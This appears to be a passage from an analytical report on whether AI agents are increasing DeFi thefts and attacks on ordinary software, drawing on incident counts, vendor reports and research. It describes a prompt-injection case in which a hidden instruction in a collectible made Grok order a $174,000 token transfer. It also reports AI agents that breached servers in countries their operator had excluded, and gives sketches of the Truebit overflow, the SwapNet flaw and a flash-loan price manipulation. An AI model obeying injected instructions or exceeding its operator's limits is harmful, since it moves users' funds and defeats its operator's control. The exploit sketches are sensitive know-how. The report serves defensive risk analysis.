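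Other neglected code may have become less safe. Zero-knowledge circuits are cryptographic programs that prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and few people understand them well enough to attack them. The security firm zkSecurity reports that the first two known exploits of live circuits came in 2026, one by friendly hackers who rescued about $1.5 million. It argues that such code used to have "accidental shelter" because thieves could find easier targets, and that this protection is disappearing. Two cases can't establish a trend, but one plausible reason for them is that language models can read unfamiliar code.

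The evidence that AI was used in the largest thefts is weaker. TRM said in May that the April attackers appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), which describes the thefts as a leap in sophistication. But North Korean groups were already skilled, and spending six months winning the trust of Drift's staff does not obviously require AI. TRM's later half-year report attributes the record number of hacks to the growing number of contracts to attack, not to AI.

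Investigators can rarely prove that an attacker used AI, because the transactions look the same with or without it. They would need the attacker's computer or the logs of the company that ran the model. Investigators learned about the AI tool in the Binance theft because the attackers had worked on Binance's own machines. Greig reports that the attackers then laundered the funds by moving them to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but that Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely than an AI agent.

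Hacken found no exploit in the second quarter that forensic evidence tied to AI tools. It did record a theft that exploited an AI chatbot, Grok. The attacker sent a wallet controlled through Grok a digital collectible that contained a hidden instruction. Grok responded with an order to transfer tokens worth about $174,000, and another program carried out the order without checking where it came from. The attacker returned the tokens minutes later.

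AI could also raise the number of thefts by putting more flawed code on the chain. Hacken believes that AI-generated code is already common in contracts, but says nobody can measure how much there is because developers seldom record which parts a model wrote. If careless use of coding tools is behind much of the increase, makers of other software would have to worry about flaws in the code they ship before worrying about who is searching it.

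The timing is also inconclusive. CertiK recorded between 52 and 69 incidents a month from October 2025 to February 2026, just after agents had shown that they could find and exploit new flaws. The count rose to 78 in March and stayed above 70 until August, when it rose again. Thieves may have needed a few months to build their tools, but new models appear every few weeks, so almost any increase would come soon after a release. Hacken calls the supposed link between releases and incidents speculation.

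Cryptocurrency prices affect the dollar figures more than the number of thefts. Ether fell to $2,178 after the Binance theft and was trading at about $1,700 in early December, so a theft of the same number of coins would have been worth about 22% less. Falling prices may therefore hide some of the growth in attacks. They also reduce what a thief can expect to earn from each contract, which should discourage some mass scanning.

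### Is all of DeFi unsafe?

In May, Manuel Aráoz called all of DeFi unsafe and described coding agents as "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities". Hacken rejects the stronger claims about AI's effect so far. In its view, models shorten the time an attacker needs but have not yet produced a new class of attack, and its incident data do not show that new models caused the quarter's thefts.

DeFi's losses look less dramatic as a share of the money it holds. Hacken's quarterly figures add up to $1.15 billion in losses for the 12 months to June 2026, close to the $1.1 billion that PYMNTS quotes for the year to late May. Bloomberg Law valued the sector at $130 billion in May. On those figures, thieves take about 0.9% of the money in DeFi each year, so a depositor would need almost one extra percentage point of interest to make up for the average loss.

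Half of that comes from Drift and KelpDAO. Without them, losses were $575 million, slightly more than the $549 million of the previous 12 months. Contract flaws account for even less. CertiK counted $151.6 million in losses from them in the first half of the year. A full year at that rate would come to about 0.23% of the money held, even if all of those losses were in DeFi.

The longer trend is also fairly reassuring. The Block reports that DeFi exploit losses in 2026 were 74% below their 2022 peak. If that compares half of 2026 with all of 2022, the annual rate has fallen by about 48%, roughly as much as the money held in DeFi has fallen since its peak in December 2021. In that case, DeFi would be about as safe per dollar as it was then.

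Individual depositors usually lose nothing or a great deal, so an average of 0.9% is little comfort to them. Savings in a neglected contract are at much higher risk than savings in a large service that many experts have examined for years. Aráoz's word "all" seems wrong for that reason. The attackers who robbed Drift spent half a year deceiving its staff, which would have been a strange choice if they could have found a comparable flaw in a large contract with a few thousand dollars of computing. The largest second-quarter theft that Hacken blames purely on a contract flaw took $18.4 million from Rhea Finance.

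His argument that defenders must fix every bug is harder to dismiss, but researchers are searching for bugs too, and thieves can't use the ones that researchers report first. Immunefi paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That is between four and seven bugs for every contract exploit, depending on whether one uses CertiK's count of exploits or TRM's. Many of the bugs were probably not worth exploiting, since the average payment was only about $16,000.

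Fears of an epidemic therefore look overstated for the period up to June 2026. The third-quarter figures are a bit more worrying. Hacken names smart contracts among the main causes of loss in that quarter. Total losses were about 54% higher than in the second quarter, although the Bitget and Liquid thefts could account for the whole increase.

These records also come almost entirely from a time when criminals could not easily get the best models. The plan to rob Drift must have begun around October 2025, when the best agents could barely cover their costs by scanning minor tokens. Mythos Preview was much better, but criminals could not just buy access to it, and they may not get an equally good open model until mid-2027. If Aráoz is right, large and long-established contracts should then start losing money to attacks on their code. More million-dollar thefts from abandoned contracts would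 be much weaker evidence for his view, because the owners had mostly stopped defending them.

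## What attack records on ordinary software show

Smart contract thefts appear on a public ledger, but break-ins to ordinary software don't, and nobody has a full count of them. Security firms and government agencies instead count the flaws that attackers have used, measure how soon attacks follow a flaw's publication, and investigate how intruders first got in. They were doing this long before AI agents existed, so their records at least provide a baseline.

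### Flaws that attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws only when it has evidence of an attack. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence unit. Additions to the catalogue rose 37% in a year, while the number of newly published flaws rose 105%.

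Private catalogues of exploited flaws are much longer than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 for the same six months, against 82 in CISA's list. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, also runs real vulnerable machines as bait. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against those machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

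| Catalogue | Period | Exploited flaws | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | First half of 2026 | 82 | 37% in the year to autumn |
| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 239 | Not given |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 | 495 | About 14% on a year earlier |
| Google | January to August 2026 | 141 | About 67% in the monthly rate since 2025 |

The 14% is an estimate based on VulnCheck's count of 884 flaws in all of 2025. The 495 are 10% more than in the second half of that year, which leaves about 434 for the first half. Google's count covers only flaws that became public and were attacked in the same period. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that this count had reached 141 by August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's growth figure as almost 100%, perhaps from comparing the same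 months of both years.

The growth is similar to the 32% rise in CertiK's count of crypto incidents other than phishing. But while a contract tracker counts thefts, a catalogue of exploited flaws counts each flaw only once, so a campaign against hundreds of organizations may add only one or two entries.

Attackers use very few of the new flaws. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. By Talos's count, attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones. According to Talos, this is because attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can reuse them against many organizations.

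AI-discovered flaws do not look especially dangerous so far. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, and compares this with 1.4% for all flaws. The comparison is loose because the 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of newly published flaws. Only about 0.6% of the flaws published in the half-year came under attack within a month, so AI-discovered flaws may attract somewhat more attacks than others of the same age.

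### How soon attacks begin

VulnCheck compares the date a flaw entered the public vulnerability register with the date of the earliest evidence of an attack. In Garrity's earlier *State of Exploitation 2026*, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. It fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from publication to attack fell from 120 days to 80.

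Attackers therefore got faster by one measure and slower by the other. Publication habits could explain some of this. Researchers have traditionally given a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before announcing it, but Hinton reports that some now publish immediately because they assume any AI can find what theirs found. A flaw that enters the register earlier is less likely to have been attacked by then, even if attackers haven't changed. In *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), Garrity also says that the register date is an imperfect guide to when a flaw became public.

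The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication has barely changed, at about 200 compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Those 200 are fewer than half of the 495, so the fall in the median must come from flaws that attackers used to leave alone for several months.

Google puts more emphasis on speed. Its researchers attribute the growth in exploitation to the fast use of serious flaws after disclosure, and explicitly not to a flood of zero-days. Greig describes their example, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent from the research company Hacktron AI found by itself. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of the announcement, and five more were using it within a week. AI found this flaw for the defenders, and attackers learned where to look from the announcement. Google thinks attackers may also use AI to work backwards from patches, which would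 be easier than finding new flaws.

### How intruders get in

Verizon (2026) reports that 31% of data breaches began when an attacker exploited a flaw. Flaws ranked ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the annual report's 19 years. They had accounted for 20% of breaches a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Machine Herald's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts stolen credentials at 13%. Verizon combines its own cases with data from incident responders, police and industry.

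Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only targeted attacks that its security firm, Mandiant, investigated. It puts exploits at 32% of intrusions in 2025. SecurityWeek lists the other main causes as phishing (11%, mostly or entirely by voice), an earlier compromise (10%), stolen credentials (9%) and phishing by email (6%). In an "earlier compromise", another intruder had already broken in, so the original cause could belong to any of the other groups.

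The dates of Verizon's jump from 20% to 31% don't fit well with AI-driven exploitation, though the jump itself looks like what one would expect from it. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they end in the month when Xiao and colleagues' agents first found new contract flaws. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). In Mandiant's cases, exploits have been the leading cause for six years in a row, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches.

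Both firms count cases rather than losses, so their figures can't show what share of losses came from software flaws. In DeFi, contract flaws caused most of the hacks TRM recorded but a small share of the money stolen. The same could be true of ordinary break-ins.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

The best evidence of AI use comes from companies that can see attackers' prompts or files. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation from September 2025, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table also includes an exploit that Google discovered and a mass attack reconstructed in detail by GreyNoise, a company whose sensors attract attackers.

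| Date | Target | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 30 organizations, a handful breached | Ran most of the operation | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Spring 2026 | European political groups and media | Helped write and debug an exploit for a new WordPress flaw | One activist chose targets and directed the agents |
| By May 2026 | An open-source administration tool | Found a flaw and wrote an exploit, in Google's view | A criminal group planned to use it widely |
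| December 2025 to August 2026 | Network and security appliances | Searched for zero-days, then wrote and tested exploits | A Chinese-speaking group built the system and took part in break-ins |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Ukrainian and other governments, mostly in Europe | Ran phishing and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Suspected Russian spies set the aims and refined the instructions |
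| December 2025 to August 2026 | A software provider and about 200 of its customers | Did nearly all the work of taking the data | Criminals directed the theft |
| August to September 2026 | 440 servers running PaperCut | Wrote the exploits and ran the attack | One attacker set limits, gave permission to continue and rarely followed up |

PaperCut is a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker warned that attackers were already exploiting flaws in it, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026). A campaign using AI agents to exploit the same flaws began four days after the warning, when an attacker who probably speaks Russian downloaded the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch. The agents compared the two versions and developed exploits. Less than four hours after starting, they had control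 of a real server in Australia. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on the attacker's recovered files, gives the same starting date and method.

The full campaign started the next morning and reached 11 organizations in its first 26 seconds. It eventually reached 395 organizations that GreyNoise could identify, in 48 countries. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including China and Brazil, but they broke into servers in both.

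The agents broke into 440 servers and collected credentials from 280 of them and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control of the victim's network at only 12 organizations, or about 3%. The 3% isn't a success rate, because the attacker made no further attempt on many of the others. Where the agents did gain full control, it took between five minutes and about two and a half hours. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access, steal data or install ransomware. By contrast, a thief who had broken into 440 smart contracts holding money would have taken money from each one.

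The evidence for AI-discovered zero-days in real attacks is thinner. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* calls the May exploit the first that it believes criminals developed with AI. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* explains that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication by taking advantage of a mistaken assumption about whom the program could trust. Google says it may have prevented the planned mass attack, but OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) says definitively that the attack was stopped. The WordPress flaw is clearer evidence of harm, because the activist used it to break into at least four websites.

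The Chinese-speaking group included two undergraduates. According to Anthropic, one of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may not all be real, but in its own laboratory the group confirmed several others in a major security product.

Most of these attackers used fairly ordinary models. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not on Mythos or Fable. The PaperCut agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex tool. Attackers didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview to break into print servers and WordPress sites, so the wait for an open model that good matters mainly for browsers and similarly hard targets.

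Some attackers didn't pay for their models. The activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen access keys for AI services, and several criminals switched to running their attacks through the accounts of companies they had just robbed. Stolen access reduces the model cost of a scan in Gervais and Zhou's formula to almost nothing, so an attacker could profit at a much lower incidence rate than an honest researcher.

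These cases show what AI can do for an attacker, but not how often attackers use it that way, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and can see only the use of its own models. Its study of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better idea of ordinary use. Of those accounts, 67% used AI to write malware and only 7% used it to move through a victim's network, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*. By November 2026, however, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a growing shift from simple prompting to teams of autonomous agents.

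### How far the pattern matches DeFi's

In DeFi, the number of exploits rose mostly because of small thefts. The PaperCut campaign looks similar, since nearly half of its victims were in education and few would have justified weeks of an expert's time. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) draws the lesson in its title from Anthropic's cases, and Carlini and colleagues predicted the same for obscure programs. But one well-documented campaign can't show that small break-ins have become more common overall.

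The two records differ most on old code. CertiK saw a growing share of exploits hit contracts more than a year old. For ordinary software, Talos says that more than a third of the flaws under attack date from 2025 or earlier, so up to two thirds are from 2026. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 47.7% of the exploited flaws it added in 2025 were from that year, so about half were older. The two firms may count differently, but their figures give no sign that attackers are turning to older flaws.

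The comparison with DeFi depends on newly found flaws in old code, not on flaws that have long been known. Talos thinks the number of published flaws has doubled because AI models are finding a great many of these new ones in widely used libraries and tools. So the search for flaws has spread to ordinary software, but defenders are doing much of the visible searching, and attackers have used only a small fraction of the flaws defenders have published. Talos expects the surge to end as the backlog runs out. It cites format-string flaws, a type of programming mistake that became known in 2000, peaked in 2005 and then declined.

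Attack records on ordinary software clearly show the third part of the pattern, large losses through keys and suppliers. Anthropic found that most intrusions by suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters began with stolen credentials. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Breaking into one software provider gave the criminals data from about 200 of its customers, and a break-in at another exposed thousands. However, nobody publishes losses by cause for ordinary software, so there is no figure to compare with DeFi's.

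### What the records could be missing

Many victims don't know that anyone has broken in. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, and the median for espionage was 122 days. These figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually discovered. GreyNoise had been watching one of the PaperCut attacker's addresses since July, and it arranged for investigators to notify victims around the clock. Without those notifications, a school whose print server the agents had entered and then ignored might never have noticed.

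Attackers can also keep exploits secret, as the Chinese-speaking group did with its private collection of working exploits. If such collections were growing quickly, the catalogues would not show it until attackers used the exploits on someone who noticed. Secrecy explains a lack of espionage cases better than a lack of crime, because criminals have to use or sell an exploit to make money from it. A thief who finds a smart contract flaw has even less reason to wait, since a rival may take the money first.

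The records are also delayed. Evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public, so the counts for recent flaws will rise. Verizon's latest figures were between seven and 18 months old when it published them. The low number of recorded attacks using AI-discovered flaws is therefore only moderately reassuring, and less so for flaws published since the summer.

### Did DeFi come first?

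If the timing claim is right, attacks should rise in DeFi first. CertiK's monthly count of crypto incidents rose above its winter range in March 2026. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws was already growing slowly in the first half of the year, and Google and Talos published the larger increases in September and October. Attacks on DeFi may have risen several months earlier than attacks on ordinary software. It is equally possible that both rose together and that CISA and the security firms took longer to learn about attacks on ordinary software.

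The documented uses of AI suggest the opposite. Anthropic detected a largely AI-run espionage campaign in September 2025, a month before Xiao and colleagues scanned live contracts, while Hacken had found no exploit in the second quarter of 2026 with forensic evidence of AI use. This doesn't prove that spies adopted agents before contract thieves did, because AI use in espionage is easier to detect. A spy needs many prompts over weeks to work through a company's network, which gives the AI provider more to notice, while a contract thief can run an open model privately and leave only a transaction.

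Whether contract exploits came first also depends on the target. In the laboratory, agents could exploit contracts about six months before they could exploit browsers, but most attackers have not needed to break into a browser. They have targeted print servers, website software and carelessly handled passwords, which agents could do at about the same time as they could steal from minor tokens. A six-month lead is still possible for hardened software. For easier targets, the two records show no reliable lead, so a school or software provider that waited for DeFi thefts to rise before preparing would probably have started too late.

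## Four differences between DeFi and ordinary software, tested one by one

Someone attacking a smart contract has four advantages over someone attacking a print server. The contract's code is public, its developers often can't change it, the attacker gets the money immediately, and the attack can make use of other contracts. If these advantages explain most of DeFi's losses, owners of ordinary software have less to learn from those losses. Each advantage changes a particular term in Gervais and Zhou's profit formula, and recent thefts and experiments give some idea of how much.

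### Public code

Public code should raise S, the share of runs on flawed programs that produce an exploit, and lower C, the cost of a run. Contracts whose developers haven't published the source code offer a natural test. Anyone can still copy their bytecode from the chain, but bytecode is a long list of elementary instructions (fetch this number, add it to that one, jump elsewhere if the result is zero) with no names or comments.

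A decompiler turns such instructions back into something like source code. It works out where the loops and branches are and writes an equivalent, readable program. It can't recover names that the compiler removed, so a function the programmer called "calculate price" may come out as "0x1446". People have long decompiled ordinary software too. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) found that AI agents that study programs without running them also work on decompiled code, mostly from the tools Ghidra and IDA Pro.

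Thieves took at least $36.7 million in six months from contracts with unpublished source code, according to a June 2026 Chainalysis analysis summarized in BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* (2026) lists the four losses: $26.2 million from Truebit, $5.9 million from Trusted Volumes, $3.2 million from Aperture Finance and $1.4 million from Ekubo.

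Truebit's contract sold a token called TRU and bought it back at prices set by a formula. Cantina (2026), a security firm, recovered the formula after the theft by decompiling the contract:

price = (100·A²·R + 200·N·A·R) / (25·N²)

Here A is the number of tokens the customer wants, N is the number in existence, and R is the contract's reserve of ether. The programmers had protected every step of the arithmetic except the addition. A contract stores numbers of limited size, and in older versions of the programming language a sum that was too large rolled over to a small number, like a car's odometer. The attacker ordered just enough TRU to make the sum roll over, which brought the price down to zero. They then sold the free tokens back to the contract for ether and repeated the process until they had 8,535 ether, worth about $26 million, at a total cost of less than $40.

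The flaw had been there since April 2021. Rekt's *Truebit* (2026) reports that a researcher known as Banteg warned about the pricing scheme that year, though apparently not about this flaw. Twelve days before robbing Truebit, the thief used the same address to take five ether from another project, Sparkle. Chainalysis concludes that the thief was searching methodically through contracts with and without published source code. It is unknown whether the thief used AI. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes a security officer at Halborn who thinks it likely, and two of Anthropic's models later reproduced the theft in simulation.

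Chainalysis's total may be too low. BlockSec's *$17M Closed-Source Smart Contract Exploit* (2026) describes a $13.4 million theft from SwapNet, a trading service with unpublished source code, that happened on the same day as the Aperture theft. SwapNet's customers had given its contract standing permission to move their tokens. The contract let users choose where to send a trade, and the attacker named the token's contract as the destination. SwapNet's contract then passed on the attacker's instruction to transfer the customers' tokens to the attacker. The decompiled SwapNet and Aperture contracts ran to thousands of lines of tangled code, which slowed BlockSec's analysts but didn't stop them.

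The four thefts made up less than 4% of the more than $1 billion that DeFi lost over the same six months, and most of the other incidents involved published code. But the two largest thefts in that total, from Drift and through KelpDAO, did not depend on a flaw in a contract, so the comparison makes secrecy look better than it is. The four thefts equal 24% of the $151.6 million that CertiK attributes to code flaws in the first half of 2026, or 33% with SwapNet included. Most large projects publish their code, so hidden contracts probably hold much less than a quarter of the money in DeFi. Per dollar held, they look no safer than published ones and may be less safe, perhaps because developers who don't publish their code also spend less on security. Cantina, for example, could not find any public audit of Truebit's contracts.

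Much ordinary software, including most of Windows, also ships without source code. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents search 12 components of the Windows kernel for unknown flaws. The agents had a decompiler, a debugger and a test machine, but no source code, hints or internet access. To get credit, an agent had to supply a program that crashed a fresh copy of Windows and explain the cause correctly. Seven models searched all 12 components, and GPT-6 Sol, the strongest, searched them again with different tools. Altogether, they found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had studied.

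The searches cost $53,500 in model fees, or about $370 per surviving flaw. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at $37 each. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only 19, but at $11 each, so attackers can already do some of this without a restricted model. Most of the flaws were in three components that read disk images. Sol found 17 in the other nine components, at about $190 each if every component cost the same to search. All the findings are crashes, and someone would still have to turn them into exploits that get past Windows' defences. Only about a quarter belonged to the two most serious classes, in which an attacker might run code or gain higher privileges.

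Kim and colleagues also measured how agents perform with less information about the program. Without symbols (the names of functions and data, which Microsoft makes available), Sol found 37% fewer flaws. With symbols but without the decompiler and its related tools, it found 67% fewer. If each set of searches cost the same, the cost per flaw rose from about $39 to $63 without symbols and to $120 without the decompiler. The experiment didn't include a test with the original source code, so the full handicap of working without it could be larger.

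Hiding code also hinders defenders, because outside researchers can't easily read it. Several of the robbed projects had also excluded their hidden contracts from their bug bounties. In Gervais and Zhou's race, a thief with o3-pro gets the money 39.5% of the time against one bounty hunter and 54.2% of the time against none. If hiding the code reduced the thief's successes by 37%, as removing the symbols reduced Sol's, the 54.2% would fall to about 34%. Applying a Windows result to contracts is crude, but it suggests that hiding code without a bounty protects the owner only slightly better than leaving it readable with one bounty hunter.

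The Windows results lend some support to Martin's view that defenders win where they know more than attackers, since knowledge of the program clearly helps. But the attackers' handicap of 1.6 to 3 times is small when models improve this quickly, and the 70% fall in tokens per successful contract exploit that Xiao and colleagues measured would more than offset it. The advantage is also useless if defenders don't act on it. Truebit's developers had the source for almost five years, but the thief found the flaw first with only the bytecode.

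Less than a year after Xiao and colleagues predicted that agents would move on to proprietary software, Kim and colleagues had an agent finding Windows flaws for $11 each. DeFi's public source code is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the comparison with ordinary software. Public code lowers an attacker's costs, but searching closed software is now cheap enough that its owners shouldn't rely on secrecy.

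### Code that stays unfixed

A patch shortens the attack window, W, by removing the flaw. If developers can patch ordinary software but not smart contracts, flaws should stay exploitable much longer in DeFi.

Many contracts can be changed. Truebit's were upgradeable, according to Cantina, and its developers could have replaced the faulty formula at any time. KelpDAO could freeze its contracts. After a thief took 116,500 of its tokens in April 2026, the compromised verifier approved a fraudulent transfer of 40,000 more, worth about $100 million. The transfer failed because KelpDAO had already frozen the receiving address, as Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) describes. But attackers can trick whoever has the power to change a contract, as they did at Drift.

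Attackers are exploiting old contracts more often this year, whether or not the owners could have fixed them. LCX (2026) reports that CertiK counted 73 exploits of contracts at least a year old in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. The rate more than tripled, and these exploits made up about 36% of the code exploits CertiK recorded in the half-year. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) lists 33 thefts from outdated tokens and contracts on BNB Chain alone, each losing between $10,000 and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Beosin says attackers use AI to scan such contracts in bulk, although few outsiders could confirm that from the transactions.

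Ordinary software can be patched, but its users are slow to do it. The flaws in CISA's catalogue should be the most urgent to fix, yet organizations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon figures in Help Net Security. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The figures are based on more than a billion records from the security company Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Organizations that keep such records are probably better at patching than those that don't.

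Equipment on the edge of a company's network, which is meant to keep intruders out, has a similar problem. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that in the previous year's study, organizations had fully patched barely half of the exploited zero-days in remote-access systems and other internet-facing devices.

By comparison, in about half of the cases in Gervais and Zhou's sample, thieves took the money within a day of the flaw becoming usable. Verizon's figure instead starts when an organization detects the flaw. Even so, an attacker with a published flaw in business software often has weeks to use it, and the PaperCut attacker found hundreds of organizations that had not installed the fix.

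Some equipment is almost as hard to change as an immutable smart contract. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner. Once a manufacturer ends support, new flaws usually go unpatched. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of computers still ran it. Even when a patch exists, it may not be installed in time. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used.

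Browsers and phones are the main exception, because their makers can send a fix to most users within days without needing a system administrator to install it. The ability to patch gives these products a real advantage over DeFi. It makes much less difference for neglected servers and old devices, whose owners can learn a good deal from what has happened to old contracts.

### Getting paid

The Truebit thief spent less than $40 and had $26 million in ether by the end of the transaction. In the formula, that $26 million is R, the revenue from a successful attack. An attacker who breaks into ordinary software still needs the victim or a buyer to pay.

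Ransomware shows that this can still be lucrative. Chainalysis put ransom payments at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. By CertiK's count, contract flaws were causing losses at a rate of roughly $300 million a year in early 2026, so ransomware has earned criminals considerably more in total. But ransomware crews attack a much larger economy and do far more work for each payment.

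Someone who sells an exploit doesn't have to deal with the victim. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. Single flaws are worth far less. Kim and colleagues valued their Windows findings at the maximum general awards in one of Microsoft's bounty programs, which pays $500 for a simple crash, $2,000 for an information leak, $5,000 for running code remotely and $8,000 for gaining higher privileges. A broker's price covers a whole chain of flaws that works reliably, and building that chain is most of the work.

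At those bounties, GPT-6 Sol's findings would be worth about $2,560 each, against $37 in model fees. An honest researcher could therefore make money from Windows flaws, even though bounty hunters struggle to break even on smart contracts. But Microsoft might pay less than the maximum. Only the first person to report a flaw normally gets paid, so if many people run the same model on the same components, most will earn nothing.

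Stolen data is another source of income, and AI could make it worth more. Carlini and colleagues used a language model to search the Enron emails and calculated that it would be worth its extra cost over a conventional tool if each password sold for more than 40 cents, or each credit card number for more than $4.48. The model also found material for blackmail without human help, such as evidence of an executive's affair with another employee. Ransomware crews could use such material to tailor their threats to each victim instead of making much the same demand of everyone.

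Carlini and colleagues suggest similar attacks on other machines. Malware on a camera or other household device could watch for financially useful information instead of just adding the device to an attack network. Malware on a web server could rewrite the login code to record passwords before the server scrambles them. An attacker whose model is wrong about 10% of targets would lose only about 10% of the income. These methods would make ordinary break-ins more profitable and reduce the work needed to turn a break-in into a payment, but they would not make the payment automatic. Even if one break-in in 20 led to payment, each payment would have to be 20 times as large as a contract theft for the average revenue to be the same.

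Thieves who exploit smart contracts sometimes lose the money again. The KelpDAO thief moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's security council can approve emergency changes. Three days after the theft, the council changed the network's software to move the ether without the thief's private key, then reversed the change in the same transaction. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) puts the thief's borrowing on lending platforms at about $236 million, so the council recovered around 30% of it. Returning the money to victims took longer. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that Arbitrum's governing body agreed to release it, but that a court order was likely to block the transfer.

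An older example is from 2016, when most Ethereum users accepted a rewritten ledger that reversed the theft of about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. In another, an English court ordered the company behind a service called Oasis to retrieve stolen assets that a thief had deposited there after taking $320 million from a service called Wormhole in 2022. The company did so through a known flaw in its own contracts.

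Such rescues need lawyers, investigators and argument among people with authority over a network. One member of Arbitrum's council described "countless hours of debates". Nobody will do that for a $2,500 theft, so the freezes reduce R mainly for the largest thefts. Someone who uses a cheap agent to rob small contracts can expect to keep nearly everything.

Schneier has long called smart contracts a bad idea because he considers human processes a security feature. The freezes support his view, since in each case people could stop or undo what the code had allowed. A bank employee who questions a large transfer provides the same protection before the money leaves. But attackers also began many of the largest thefts by exploiting human processes. Drift's attackers met its staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust, and Binance's attackers used a fake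 job interview. A human check helps most when it comes with a delay and the attacker has not already deceived the person doing the checking.

Of the four differences, instant payment holds up best. It makes small contract flaws worth exploiting, whereas most small flaws in ordinary software are not. DeFi's experience applies almost unchanged to software that moves money directly, but the number of DeFi thefts is a poor guide to how many break-ins owners of other software should expect.

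### Contracts that call one another

Composability raises R in a different way, by letting a thief take more than the flawed contract holds. It also lets a thief attack without capital, through flash loans. With invented figures, an attack might go like this:

1. The thief borrows $10 million and uses $5 million of it to buy 2.5 million units of a thinly traded token. The purchase pushes the price from $1 to $3.
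2. They deposit the tokens with a lender that reads the inflated price and so values them at $7.5 million.
3. The lender lets them borrow 80% of that value, or $6 million.
4. The thief now has $11 million, repays the flash loan and its fee, and keeps nearly $1 million. The lender is left with tokens that will soon be worth $2.5 million again.

All of this happens in one transaction. If the price rises less than expected and the thief can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the flash lender still has its $10 million. The theft can work without a programming error in any of the services, because the lender made the mistake of trusting a price that one customer could move.

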